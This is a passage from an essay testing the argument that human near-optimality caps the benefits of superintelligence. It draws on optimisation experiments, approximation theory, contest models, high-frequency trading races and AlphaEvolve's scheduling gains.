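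The group of 20 did better than the average person here too. Each person looked at only 3.6% of the possible selections for a problem, but together they looked at 42%. At least one person found the best selection for each of the eight problems, so a perfect solver could not have improved on the group's most valuable result for any of them.

A larger experiment found a bigger gap. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, analysed the work of 1,289 people in Britain recruited through the website Prolific. Each person got ten packing problems with 18 items and had three minutes for each problem. The items' weights and values rose closely together, so few items were clearly better choices than others. Without help, people achieved about 90% of the greatest possible value and found the best selection about 20% of the time. Random packing achieved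 about 60% of the greatest possible value. A perfect solver would therefore get about 11% more value than people do, roughly four times the gain that Murawski and Bossaerts' results allow.

Higher pay did not reduce this gap. People in one group received £2 for the task plus 20p for each percentage point above 70%, so a perfect score would have paid £8. They averaged 88.6%, compared with 89.7% for people who received no bonus, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Low stakes are therefore a poor explanation for the gap on this task. The result is weaker evidence about the WeChat game, where the rewards encouraged speed rather than quality.

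Software helped only a little. Some participants saw a selection suggested by a machine-learning model. In the group with the best model, the suggestions averaged 92% of the greatest possible value, and people averaged 92.6%. They would have done better by always submitting the better of their own selection and the model's, but they sometimes submitted a worse one, even though the screen showed both values. Chollet's point that people can get most of a machine's advantages from tools therefore depends on their using the tools well.

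The knapsack problem also has a yes-or-no version, which asks whether any selection can reach a target value. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* reports that people answered such questions correctly 78% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. A person whose selections usually come within 3% of the best can still answer wrong if the target falls inside that 3%. Counting correct answers can therefore make people look mediocre at a task even when the value they achieve is nearly perfect.

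### What the experiments leave out

Each of these tasks has one agreed goal, such as a shorter tour or a more valuable knapsack, and gives people complete information that doesn't change while they work. De Smet points out that real planners must also handle vehicle capacities, road networks and business rules. De Smet still sees a need for human planners, mainly to decide what the software should optimise and to change it when the business changes. A 9% gap on a map task doesn't measure how well people make those decisions.

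The evidence comes mostly from puzzles like these because measuring how close people come to the best answer requires knowing that answer. Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem partly because a computer can find the best selection, whereas establishing the correct diagnosis for a patient may cost too much. The best evidence that people come close therefore comes from tasks that computers can already solve exactly at the sizes used in the experiments. Nobody has comparable figures for medicine, company strategy or most of science, where the gaps could be much larger than 10%.

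## Why a small percentage can hide a large difference

Even when researchers know the best possible answer, the percentage gap depends on what they measure and where they start counting. In the earlier example of four towns at the corners of a rectangle, the shortest tour is 14 km, so a 16 km tour has a gap of 14.3%. If the van's depot is 43 km from the first town, every plan includes an extra 86 km. The totals become 100 km and 102 km, and the gap falls to 2%, even though the planner chose the same tour and still wastes 2 km.

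Converting the distances to miles would not change the percentage gap, because it multiplies both lengths by the same number. Amano and Makino (2020) point out in *A 3/4 Differential Approximation Algorithm for Traveling Salesman Problem* that the ratio of an answer to the best one changes when a measure f(x) is replaced with a + b·f(x). The added constant a causes this change, since the multiplier b cancels out.

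Real work includes many such constants. Suppose the shortest route through 24 addresses takes two hours of driving, and a driver's own route takes 11% longer, or about 13 minutes. If unloading takes ten minutes at each address, the whole round takes 360 minutes on the best route and 373 on the driver's, a gap of 3.7%. A psychologist who studies routes and a manager who studies shifts would correctly report different gaps for the same driver.

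### From costs to profits

Adding the same amount to both the human and the optimal score shrinks the percentage gap between them, and subtracting the same amount enlarges it. Profit, for example, is revenue minus costs. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 96, which are 5% above the minimum. Optimal planning would cut costs by 4.8%, to 96/1.05, or 91.4, and more than double the profit, from 4 to 8.6.

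How much the gain grows depends on the margin. If costs take up a share c of revenue and have a gap of g, removing the gap raises profit by

c/(1 − c) × g/(1 + g).

If costs are 96% of revenue, they are 24 times profit, so cutting them by 4.8% raises profit by 114%. If costs are 70% of revenue, they are about 2.3 times profit, and the same percentage cut raises profit by only 11%.

The example also assumes that better planning reduces every kind of cost. Better routes save fuel and drivers' hours but not rent or insurance. If only a fifth of the company's costs are 5% too high and the rest can't come down, the saving is 0.9 and profit still rises by 23%, from 4 to 4.9.

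The larger percentage doesn't mean that people plan badly. A company with equally good planners, and so the same 5% gap, but costs of 99.9 could raise its profit from 0.1 to about 4.9, nearly fifty times as much. For a company that breaks even, the percentage increase is undefined.

The profit figure also overstates what everyone else gains. In the original example, optimal planning frees resources worth 4.6, whether the owners keep the money or pass it on in lower prices. Someone estimating how much richer better planning could make the world should compare that 4.6 with the resources the company uses. An owner deciding what to pay for a better planner, or anyone whose rivals compete on thin margins, should compare it with the profit of 4.

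### Measured from a random answer

People's tours look better when compared with a random tour than their gap from the optimum suggests. Suppose 24 cities lie at random in a square with sides of 1 km. Two random points in the square are on average about 0.52 km apart, so a tour in random order, which has 24 links of that average length, is about 12.5 km long. The shortest tour averages about 4.1 km, so a random tour is about three times as long, a gap of roughly 200%. The average person in the WeChat game had a gap of 11%, and so avoided about 95% of the extra length of a random tour.

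The 95% is an estimate, because the cities in the game may not have been spread evenly at random, but the figure is not very sensitive to this. If random tours were only 2.5 times as long as the best ones, people would still have closed 93% of the gap between the two.

The same calculation for the two knapsack experiments gives a surprising comparison:

| Task | People's distance from the best | Random answer's distance from the best | Share of the distance people cover |
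|---|---|---|---|
| 24-city tours (Yan and colleagues) | 11% | about 200% (estimate) | about 95% |
| Knapsacks (Murawski and Bossaerts) | 2.6% | 14.7% | 82% |
| Knapsacks (Sühr and colleagues) | about 10% | about 40% | about 75% |

In percentage terms, people come about four times closer to the best answer in Murawski and Bossaerts' knapsack problems than in the tours. But they do better on the tours when performance is measured from a random answer, because filling a knapsack at random already comes fairly close to the best value. Getting within a small percentage of the best answer therefore takes less skill in the knapsack problems than in the tours.

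Yan and colleagues make a similar correction when they score single steps of a tour. They check whether each chosen city comes next on a best tour through the remaining cities, then adjust for lucky guesses. With four cities left, a random guess has at least a 25% chance of being correct. If that chance is exactly 25%, a person who chooses correctly 70% of the time gains 45 of the 75 percentage points available above chance, or 60% of the possible improvement.

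Random answers are a sensible baseline for measuring skill, but a delivery company deciding whether to replace its dispatcher needs to know how much it would save compared with the dispatcher's present routes. *Assessment of approximate algorithms* (1986), which deals with choosing sites for facilities, warns that even a plausible reference value can lead to disputable conclusions.

### A ratio that withstands shifts

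Mathematicians criticised percentage error long before anyone used it to argue about superintelligence. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, objected to its customary use and set out the conditions a proper measure should meet. As Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarise them in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the measure should be zero for the best answer, get smaller as answers improve, and give the same result for matching answers to equivalent problems. Percentage error fails the last condition, because adding 86 km to every tour produces an equivalent problem but changes the percentage.

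Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an Approximation Measure*, built a theory in which two problems count as equivalent if one is a shifted or rescaled version of the other. Their differential approximation ratio uses the worst allowed answer as well as the best. For a task where smaller is better, it is

(worst − answer) / (worst − best).

The best answer scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the rectangle, the worst tour is 18 km, so the 16 km tour scores (18 − 16)/(18 − 14), or 0.5. With the distant depot, it scores (104 − 102)/(104 − 100), which is also 0.5, because the constant is in every term and cancels in both subtractions.

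The differential ratio also stays the same when we rewrite the minimization problem as an equivalent maximization problem. If we replace each distance d between two towns with 10 − d and look for the longest tour instead of the shortest, the three tours measure 26, 24 and 22 km and rank in the same order. The middle one was 14.3% worse than the best and is now only 7.7% worse, but its differential ratio is still 0.5.

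The ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on the worst allowed answer, which nobody would choose. The longest tour through 24 random points in the 1 km square is roughly 18 km, so the average person would score about 0.97, and someone who visited the points in random order would score about 0.4. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. If roadworks ruled out the 18 km tour of the rectangle, the 16 km tour would become the worst one left and its score would fall from 0.5 to zero, even though neither that tour nor the best one had changed.

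Another approach is to rank the answers instead of comparing their lengths. Gutin and colleagues use the domination ratio, the share of all allowed answers that a given answer equals or beats. In their five-city example, the twelve possible tours have lengths 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14. A simple program finds the tour of length 7, which has an optimality gap of 75% and a differential ratio of 0.7. Its domination ratio is 0.67, because it is at least as short as eight of the twelve tours, counting itself.

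Ranks can hide large differences too, especially on maps with more cities. With 24 cities, a tour could be shorter than all but a billionth of the alternatives and still be longer than about 13 trillion of them. A rank also doesn't show how much shorter those better tours are.

### One solution to two problems

Suppose a university is choosing a panel from ten departments with 100 candidates each, and no two members may come from the same department. In a graph of this problem, each candidate is a point, and a link joins any two who can't serve together. The points form ten separate groups of 100, with every pair within a group linked.

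An independent set is a set of points with no links between them, which here means a permissible panel. The largest has 10 members, one from each department. A vertex cover is a set of points that contains at least one end of every link, which here means a list of people to leave out so that no conflict remains. The smallest has 990 names. The points outside a vertex cover always form an independent set, so choosing the people to leave out also determines the panel.

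Suppose an organiser appoints one person to a panel and rejects 999, when the best solution would appoint ten and reject 990. The list of rejections is only 0.9% longer than the minimum, but the panel is 90% smaller than the maximum. A perfect solver could shorten the list by less than 1% and make the panel ten times as large.

The first premise of the ceiling argument, that people's answers are close to the best possible, is therefore true of the list but false of the panel. Which description to use depends on whether the university cares about the number of rejections or the number of members, not on the organiser's ability. Here it clearly cares about the number of members.

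The differential ratio is the same for both problems. The worst cover contains all 1,000 points, so the organiser scores (1,000 − 999)/(1,000 − 990), or 0.1. The worst independent set is the empty one, with a value of zero, as *Parameterized (in)approximability of subset problems* (2013) notes. The panel of one therefore scores (1 − 0)/(10 − 0), which is also 0.1.

A standard heuristic for vertex cover picks any link that the cover does not yet touch, adds both of its ends, and repeats until no such link remains. Any cover must contain at least one end of each picked link, so the heuristic's cover is never more than twice the minimum size. In the university's case, the heuristic pairs off all 100 candidates in each department and rejects everybody. Its rejection list is only 1% longer than necessary, but it leaves nobody for the panel.

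### How close a fast method can guarantee to come

Theorists also compare problems by the best approximation ratio that a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can guarantee. Among NP-hard problems, these guarantees range from arbitrarily close to optimal to almost nonexistent.

On flat maps, the travelling salesman problem is relatively easy to approximate. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time approximation schemes for it. The user chooses any percentage above zero, such as 1%, and the scheme always finds a tour that exceeds the shortest possible length by no more than that. Arora's version repeatedly divides the map into smaller squares and allows routes to cross the borders only at certain points. It finds good routes through the small squares and combines them into routes through larger ones. More crossing points allow better tours but take more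 work. The running time grows roughly like n × (log n)^(c/ε), where n is the number of cities, ε is the permitted gap and c is a constant, so halving the gap squares the second factor.

The guarantees are weaker when distances are less regular. Amano and Makino report that when the cities need not lie on a flat map, but a direct trip is never longer than a detour, a fast method can guarantee a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest possible length. They also report that no fast method can guarantee a ratio of 117/116 (a gap of about 0.9%) unless P = NP.

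If the distances between towns can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within a fixed ratio of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose we want to know whether a round trip can visit each of 24 towns once using only existing roads, a problem that is NP-hard in general. We set the distance between two towns to 1 km if a road joins them and to a million kilometres if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour is 24 km, and otherwise it is more than a million. A method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the shortest tour would return at most 24,000 km in the first case, so its result would show whether the round trip exists. The same construction, with larger numbers, works for any number of towns and any fixed factor.

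Adding another million kilometres to every distance in this table makes even the worst tour less than twice as long as the best. The order of the tours stays the same, and finding the best one is as hard as before. The differential ratio of each tour also stays the same. Amano and Makino prove that a fast method can guarantee a differential ratio of at least 3/4 on any table of distances.

MAX-3SAT lies between the extremes. Given a list of statements such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", the task is to set each letter to true or false so that as many statements as possible hold. Each statement fails for only one of the eight ways to set its three letters, so random settings satisfy 7/8 of the statements on average. A program can guarantee that share by setting the letters one at a time, always choosing the value that would satisfy more statements on average if the remaining letters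 were set at random. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, even when some setting satisfies every statement.

Suppose all the statements in a puzzle can be true at once, and choosing answers by coin toss satisfies 87.5% of them on average. A person who satisfied 95% would be only 5% below the maximum, but would have covered just 60% of the distance from coin tosses to a perfect answer. If the statements describe the conditions for a circuit to work, satisfying 95% of them may be no more useful than satisfying 87.5%, because a single unmet condition can make the circuit fail.

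Maximum clique, the search for the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, is among the hardest problems to approximate. In a network of n points, returning a single point is always within a factor of n of the best answer, because no group can have more than n points. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a factor of n^0.99, or of n raised to any other fixed exponent below 1. The same limit applies to maximum independent set, the search for the largest group with no links between its points, because swapping links and gaps turns one problem into the other. Gutin and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, maximum clique, independent set and vertex cover are also hard when a method is judged by its domination ratio, the share of possible answers that its own answer is guaranteed to match or beat.

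People drew the measured tours on flat maps, an unusually favourable case because theory already allows answers arbitrarily close to the best. Their near-optimal tours are therefore not evidence that near-optimal answers to NP-hard problems in general are easy to find.

### Which limits depend on which assumptions

The limits for tours, MAX-3SAT and clique need no assumption beyond P ≠ NP, so they survived the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Other results had relied on that hypothesis or its stronger form. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives three examples:

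- The hypothesis implied that finding the largest clique among n points takes time that grows like 2 to a fixed multiple of n.
- It also implied that finding a clique of a chosen size k can't be much faster than checking every group of k points, which takes about n^k steps.
- The stronger form implied that finding two lists of zeros and ones that never both have a one in the same position can't be much faster than comparing every pair of lists.

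These claims now lack a proof based on the hypothesis, but they could still be true. They concern the time needed for exact answers, and losing them does not weaken the limit on approximating clique. Fortnow adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. The algorithm has a tiny practical effect even on the problems it covers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

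Another October result strengthened the limits on approximation. Many of these limits had depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain kind of constraint puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI proved the conjecture, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) records that the proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) explains that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, the conjecture makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method called semidefinite programming. One of these problems is Max Cut, which asks how to divide a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP.

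### Where the small percentage is the right number

The theorems about approximation help critics of the ceiling argument less than they may seem to, because they limit machines too. If P ≠ NP, any fast program, however intelligent its designer, will on some networks find a clique far smaller than the largest. The room for improvement on those networks is enormous, but that is no reason to expect a superintelligence to achieve it.

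Like NP-hardness, these limits concern only the worst case. Independent set is among the hardest problems to approximate, but anyone who understands the university's rule can solve that case by taking one candidate from each department. So a hardness theorem cannot show that people do badly on the cases they meet in practice. Critics and defenders both need to measure how well people do on those cases.

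Defenders can also object to a critic who chooses the measure after seeing the gap. Subtracting enough from both numbers can make almost any small percentage difference large, as with the company that nearly broke even. The fair procedure is to decide first what people want more or less of, then calculate the gap in that.

Sometimes the small percentage is the right measure. Suppose a delivery fleet burns a million litres of fuel a year, in proportion to the distance it drives, and its routes are 11% longer than the shortest possible. Perfect routes would save about 99,000 litres, or 9.9%. The reductions in fuel use and exhaust fumes don't depend on the company's profit or on how long a random route would have been.

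## Contests in which a small edge decides the outcome

A fleet's fuel saving is proportional to the improvement in its routes, but a small cost advantage can win an entire contract. Suppose a customer will give all its deliveries to the lowest bidder, and one company can bid as low as £99,000 while its rival can't go below £100,000. The first company gets all the work, although its costs are only 1% lower.

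The payoff in a contest depends on rank, so a small difference in quality can make a large difference in payoff. This challenges the last premise of the ceiling argument, that a small gain on a task has only small consequences. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen gives the examples of a horse that wins by a fraction of a second and a chess player whose moves are each slightly better than the opponent's. The objection holds even if people's answers are within a few percent of the best, because those few percent can decide who wins.

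### How often the better side wins

The better side sometimes loses, and how often depends on the contest. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort or quality into a chance of winning. The best-known one comes from work that Gordon Tullock published in 1980 on competition for political favours. If one side has quality x and the other has quality y, the first side wins with probability

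x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r determines how much quality matters. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and as r grows the better side wins more often. The table applies the formula to three edges. On the 24-city maps in the WeChat game, a perfect solver had an edge of about 0.3% over the shortest human tour and 11% over the average one.

| Edge in quality | Chance of winning at r = 1 | At r = 20 | At r = 100 |
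|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 50.1% | 51.5% | 57.4% |
| 5% | 51.2% | 72.6% | 99.2% |
| 11% | 52.6% | 89.0% | over 99.99% |

A 5% edge therefore makes almost no difference in one contest and nearly guarantees a win in another. The exponent r can be interpreted as a measure of luck, with higher values meaning that luck matters less. The formula holds exactly if chance multiplies each side's quality by a random factor whose logarithm follows a Gumbel distribution. That factor typically changes the result by a little over 1% at r = 100, by about 6% at r = 20, and by a factor of three or four at r = 1. A 5% edge is thus large compared with the effect of chance at r = 100 and tiny compared with it at r = 1. These values of r are only illustrations, and the value for any real contest would have to be estimated from past results.

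Tullock's formula uses only the ratio of the two qualities, so 105 against 100 gives the same chance of winning as 10.5 against 10. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that this is only one of two basic families of formula. In the other, the chance depends on the difference, so a lead of 5 counts for more than a lead of 0.5. The choice of formula matters because, as with the distant depot, adding the same distance to two routes brings their ratio closer to 1 but leaves the difference unchanged, so the van with 2 km further to drive still loses if luck in traffic plays no part.

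### Many rounds against the same opponent

A small edge can decide a contest that involves a lot of luck if the same two sides repeat it and keep what they win. Suppose two players start with 100 coins each. The loser of each round hands over one coin, and they play until one of them has all 200. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins all the coins about 98% of the time.

This is a version of the gambler's ruin problem with equal stakes, which has a short proof. If a sequence of rounds ends with the stronger player holding all the coins, reversing every result gives a sequence that ends with the weaker player holding them all. The stronger player won exactly 100 more rounds than the weaker one in the original sequence, so it is (51/49)^100, or about 55, times as likely as the reversed one. Every sequence that the stronger player wins can be paired with a reversed one in this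 way, so the odds of the stronger player winning are about 55 to 1, or 98.2%.

The result also matches Tullock's formula with x = 51, y = 49 and r = 100, where r is the number of coins each player starts with. A long series of nearly even rounds can therefore be as reliable as a single contest with hardly any luck, but the average game lasts about 4,800 rounds. If the players start with ten coins each, the average game lasts only about 100 rounds, and the stronger player wins just 60% of the time.

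### From a chess move to a match

Chess players' ratings make it possible to do a similar calculation for a real game. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, with Komodo, a chess program that had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The difference is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1.19)), or 0.94. If Komodo won 94% of games and lost the rest, it would lose a five-game match only by losing at least three games. That would happen about once in 500 matches, so it would win 99.8% of them.

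The calculation treats an expected score as a chance of winning and ignores draws, which are common in top-level chess. A score of 0.94 could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of games, draws 12% and loses none. It would then fail to win a match only if all five games were draws, which would happen less than once in 500 matches. So in this example the simplification slightly understates the advantage. A bigger weakness is that chess programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so a difference of 476 points between a program and a person is only approximate.

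The player in the example also starts with a large edge, scoring 94% in single games. Playing five games increases a small edge very little. A lead of 7 rating points gives an expected score of 51% in a single game and, if there are no draws, a 52% chance of winning the match.

A small edge on each move can grow into a large one over a single game. Suppose the first player to blunder loses, and one player chooses a sound move 99% of the time and the other 99.5%. Their rates of sound moves differ by only half a percentage point, but the weaker player blunders twice as often, so the stronger player wins about two games in three and about 79% of best-of-five matches.

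### Races that last a few microseconds

Stock exchanges provide unusually good data on contests won by tiny margins. When the price of a share-index contract changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares in London at the old price become out of date. Fast traders rush to accept these offers, and the traders who posted them rush to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

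Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examined 2.2 billion messages, including failed ones, from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been close enough together to look like a race.

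The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A typical race was worth only about £2, but the races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, roughly $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

Luck still decides some races. In about 4% of them, the message that reached the exchange later won because it passed through the exchange's computers more quickly. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses. They were so close in speed that any of them could lose to another, while slower firms seldom had a chance.

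Other trading firms profit from an edge in accuracy. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time, enough to "make billions". A trader with that success rate would need about 18,000 equal, independent bets to have a 98% chance of being ahead. A firm that trades all day can place that many bets, but a person choosing a career or a government deciding on a war cannot.

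In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested whether high-speed trading firms gain from being fast or only from being faster than others. They studied 16 firms trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. A firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its reaction time did. Their estimates imply that the fastest firm took in about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. It earned no more per krona traded, so its higher revenue came from trading more. Firms that moved up the ranking after the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections also did better, which is some evidence that speed caused the higher revenue.

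Whether these edges count as small again depends on the baseline. A lead of ten microseconds is large compared with the reaction time of the fastest firm in Stockholm in 2014, which was also about ten microseconds. But it is less than a tenth of a percent of the 13 milliseconds that the fastest cable between Chicago and New York took to carry a message in 2010.

### A market with thin margins

In retail markets, the value of a small edge depends on how customers respond to it. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied sellers of computer memory on Pricewatch, a website that listed dozens of small shops with the cheapest first. They combined a year of hourly prices with sales figures from a firm that ran several of the shops. The firm's lowest-quality memory had a price elasticity of demand of −20 or stronger, meaning that a 1% price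 increase would reduce its sales by about 20%.

Suppose a shop cuts all its costs by 5% and lowers its price by the same percentage. If the elasticity stays at −20 and rivals don't respond, it sells 2.8 times as much and earns about 2.65 times the profit. The saving would be valuable to any shop owner with a thin margin, but here it also wins customers from other shops.

But the shops protected themselves by making their prices harder to compare. Some listed a module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping, until Pricewatch limited shipping charges. Others advertised a poor module with no warranty, then persuaded customers to buy a better one. With demand so sensitive to price, the standard formula suggests a profit margin of only 3% to 6%, but Ellison and Ellison found an average markup of about 12%. In Tullock's terms, the shops had lowered r, so a shop whose only advantage was a slightly lower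 price would have gained less from it.

Most customers may not choose the cheapest seller. *Estimating Firm-Level Demand at a Price Comparison Site* (Baye, Gatti and colleagues, 2004) estimated that only about 13% of customers on the comparison site Kelkoo simply bought from whoever had the lowest price. The elasticity of demand was about −2 for a seller with no rivals and −6 for one with ten rivals. *Clicks, Discontinuities, and Firm Demand Online* (Baye, Gatti and colleagues, 2009) found that a seller received 60% more clicks when it had the lowest price, which is a real advantage but far less than winning the whole market.

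### Superstars

Small differences in talent can also bring large differences in income. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* describes the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 explanation. Rosen observed that the top performers in many professions earn far more than those just below them, although most customers can barely tell them apart. He argued, first, that a second-rate performance is a poor substitute for a first-rate one, so people would rather hear one excellent singer than several mediocre ones. Second, recordings and broadcasts let one performer serve a huge audience at little extra cost.

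Suppose a million listeners each want one album. They value the best singer's album at £10 and the second-best singer's at £9.90, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the second singer cuts the price to almost zero, the best singer can charge nearly 10p more and still sell to everyone. The best singer earns almost £100,000 and the other earns nothing. If they competed for an audience of 500 in a concert hall instead, the same difference in quality would be worth only £50, so recording makes it worth 2,000 times as much.

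Real superstar incomes are weaker evidence for the effect of a small edge than the example suggests. The Minneapolis Fed's article mentions a year in which the band U2 earned $69 million and Aerosmith $25 million, but nobody has measured how much better U2 is. Fame, marketing and luck may explain much of the difference in income.

### Who gains when somebody wins

If the best singer in the example retired, the second-best singer's income would change completely, but each listener would lose at most 10p of £10 worth of pleasure. A small edge can therefore decide who gets a reward without adding much to the total value produced.

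Grace argues that in contests generally, a competitor can keep benefiting from improvement as long as the opponent keeps fighting back, so in one sense there is plenty of room to improve on human performance. But a zero-sum contest creates no extra value, and if both sides invest in getting better, both may end up where they started. An AI could beat people at such a task, but it would win no more than people were already competing for.

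High-speed trading is a contest of this kind. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, summarises a study by Budish, Cramton and Shim of two American securities whose prices normally move together. The typical opportunity to profit from a brief difference between the prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, because firms had become faster, yet its value stayed the same. One cable between Chicago and New York cost $300 million to build and carried messages only 3 milliseconds faster than before. In Budish, Cramton and Shim's model, ordinary investors pay for the race, and total value falls even though each firm has good reason to take part.

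Many contests are not zero-sum, however. When a shop wins customers by cutting its price, those customers save money. Even when a contest creates nothing, who wins can matter a great deal to everyone else, as in a war or an election. So Grace's point is a good reason to doubt that a small edge would make the world much richer, but a weaker reason not to worry about who ends up in control.

### Luck and resources

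At r = 1, an 11% edge wins only 53% of the time, so a superintelligence that played a few such rounds would often lose. Luck also encourages the weaker side to keep trying. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (2020) models two players who fight a series of battles, with each victory pulling the contest towards the winner's side. If Tullock's formula decides each battle, both players keep making an effort until the last one, and the player who has fallen behind sometimes takes the lead. If the greater effort always wins instead, a player who is behind may have no reason to continue.

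Reducing luck magnifies a disadvantage in resources as much as an advantage in skill, so it would help the more skilful side only if the two sides had similar resources. Suppose the quality in Tullock's formula is skill multiplied by resources, and one side has 5% more skill but half the resources. Its quality is then 52.5% of its opponent's. At r = 1 it still wins about a third of the time, but at r = 20, where luck matters less, its chance of winning is less than one in 100,000.

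Reserves matter in the coin game too. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round, but only 10 coins against the opponent's 100, loses everything about two-thirds of the time, because an early losing streak is likely to use up those 10 coins. Once the stronger player has 100 coins, the opponent's wealth hardly matters. Even against an opponent with unlimited coins, the stronger player then has a 98% chance of never going broke. The more skilful side needs enough reserves to survive its bad luck, and that may be far less than its opponent has.

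Grace doubts that intelligence usually decides who holds power. Elephants, for example, are much smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also help, and AI systems may lack them. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2%, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Elected representatives are smarter than average, but not by much.

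Branwen, by contrast, argues that small differences in mental ability help to determine who does leading research, becomes rich or gets into a top university. People's mental abilities vary little in absolute terms; most people, for example, can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Both views can be right, because an ability can strongly affect who gets a rare position but only modestly affect the average person's pay, most of which does not depend on winning a contest. The evidence on contests and pay does not show how much power a much greater intelligence would win against people who began with most of the money, institutions and weapons.

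### When a small edge is decisive

A small edge outweighs luck only over many rounds. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round wins a best-of-101 series only 58% of the time, a best-of-1,001 series 74% of the time, and a series of about 10,000 rounds 98% of the time. High-speed traders can make that many trades in a few weeks. Countries hold elections every few years, and major wars are rarer still, so a 1% edge in either could go unnoticed for centuries. To win such contests reliably, the better side would need a much larger edge, or luck would have to matter much less.

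The gains from each round also have to carry over to the next for a small edge to be decisive, because only then can the loser be forced out of the game. If the two players start every round with 100 coins each, the stronger player wins 51% of the rounds however long they play, and the weaker player never goes broke. The edge then has only a small effect, as the ceiling argument predicts. Many parts of life work like this. A shop that loses a customer today can win another tomorrow, and a party that loses an election can usually stand in the next one.

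Finally, the edge must last long enough to decide the contest before the opponent can copy it. Suppose the weaker player in the coin game learns to play equally well after 500 rounds. By then the stronger player has, on average, 110 coins to the opponent's 90. The game is fair from then on, so each player's chance of taking everything equals their share of the coins. The stronger player's overall chance of winning falls from 98% to 55%.

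Rivals in high-speed trading copied one another. Baron and colleagues found that in 2010 the fastest firm reacted in about 62 microseconds, while the five fastest as a group took over 1,280. By 2014 the leader needed only about 10 microseconds, and the group had nearly caught up with it. But a few firms still took most of the revenue, because some firm was always first. Copying removed old advantages but not the reward for new ones, so a firm had to keep improving to stay ahead.

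An opponent may also have access to the same AI, so Barak and Edelman's comparison of AI with people who use AI matters here. Branwen notes that in games such as chess and Go, teams of people and programs no longer play better than the program alone. A person can still match the program by playing its moves. Grace suggests that if both sides in a court case hire AI lawyers, the improvements in prosecution and defence may cancel out. This requires both sides to have systems of similar quality at the same time. A developer that kept a much better system to itself would have an edge that others couldn't match just by buying AI.

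The people who set the rules can also make an edge worth less. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then match them all at once instead of handling them one by one. Romero explains that this would greatly reduce the value of being slightly faster. A trader with a 10-microsecond lead would beat a rival to the cut-off only if the news arrived within a particular 10 microseconds of the interval, or about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, both orders would arrive in time, and the better price would win.

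## Many small gains, and gains from speed and number

A small improvement can matter even without an opponent to beat, if it applies to enough work. Saving 1% of one van's fuel is hardly worth an afternoon's planning, but saving 1% across a national fleet may pay for a team of engineers. Several small gains can also multiply together. And a machine whose answers are no better than a person's may produce them much faster, or run as thousands of copies.

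### Small savings on large operations

Google uses a program called Borg to assign jobs to the machines in its data centres. A job needs both processor time and memory, so a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a new rule for placing jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year by then.

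The rule came from an AI system, also called AlphaEvolve. Users give it a working program and a way to score changes. Language models propose changes, the system scores each new version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further changes. For this task, according to VentureBeat, the score came from a simulator of Google's data centres based on past workloads. The 0.7% gain is measured against the old rule rather than the best possible schedule, so even better schedules may exist.

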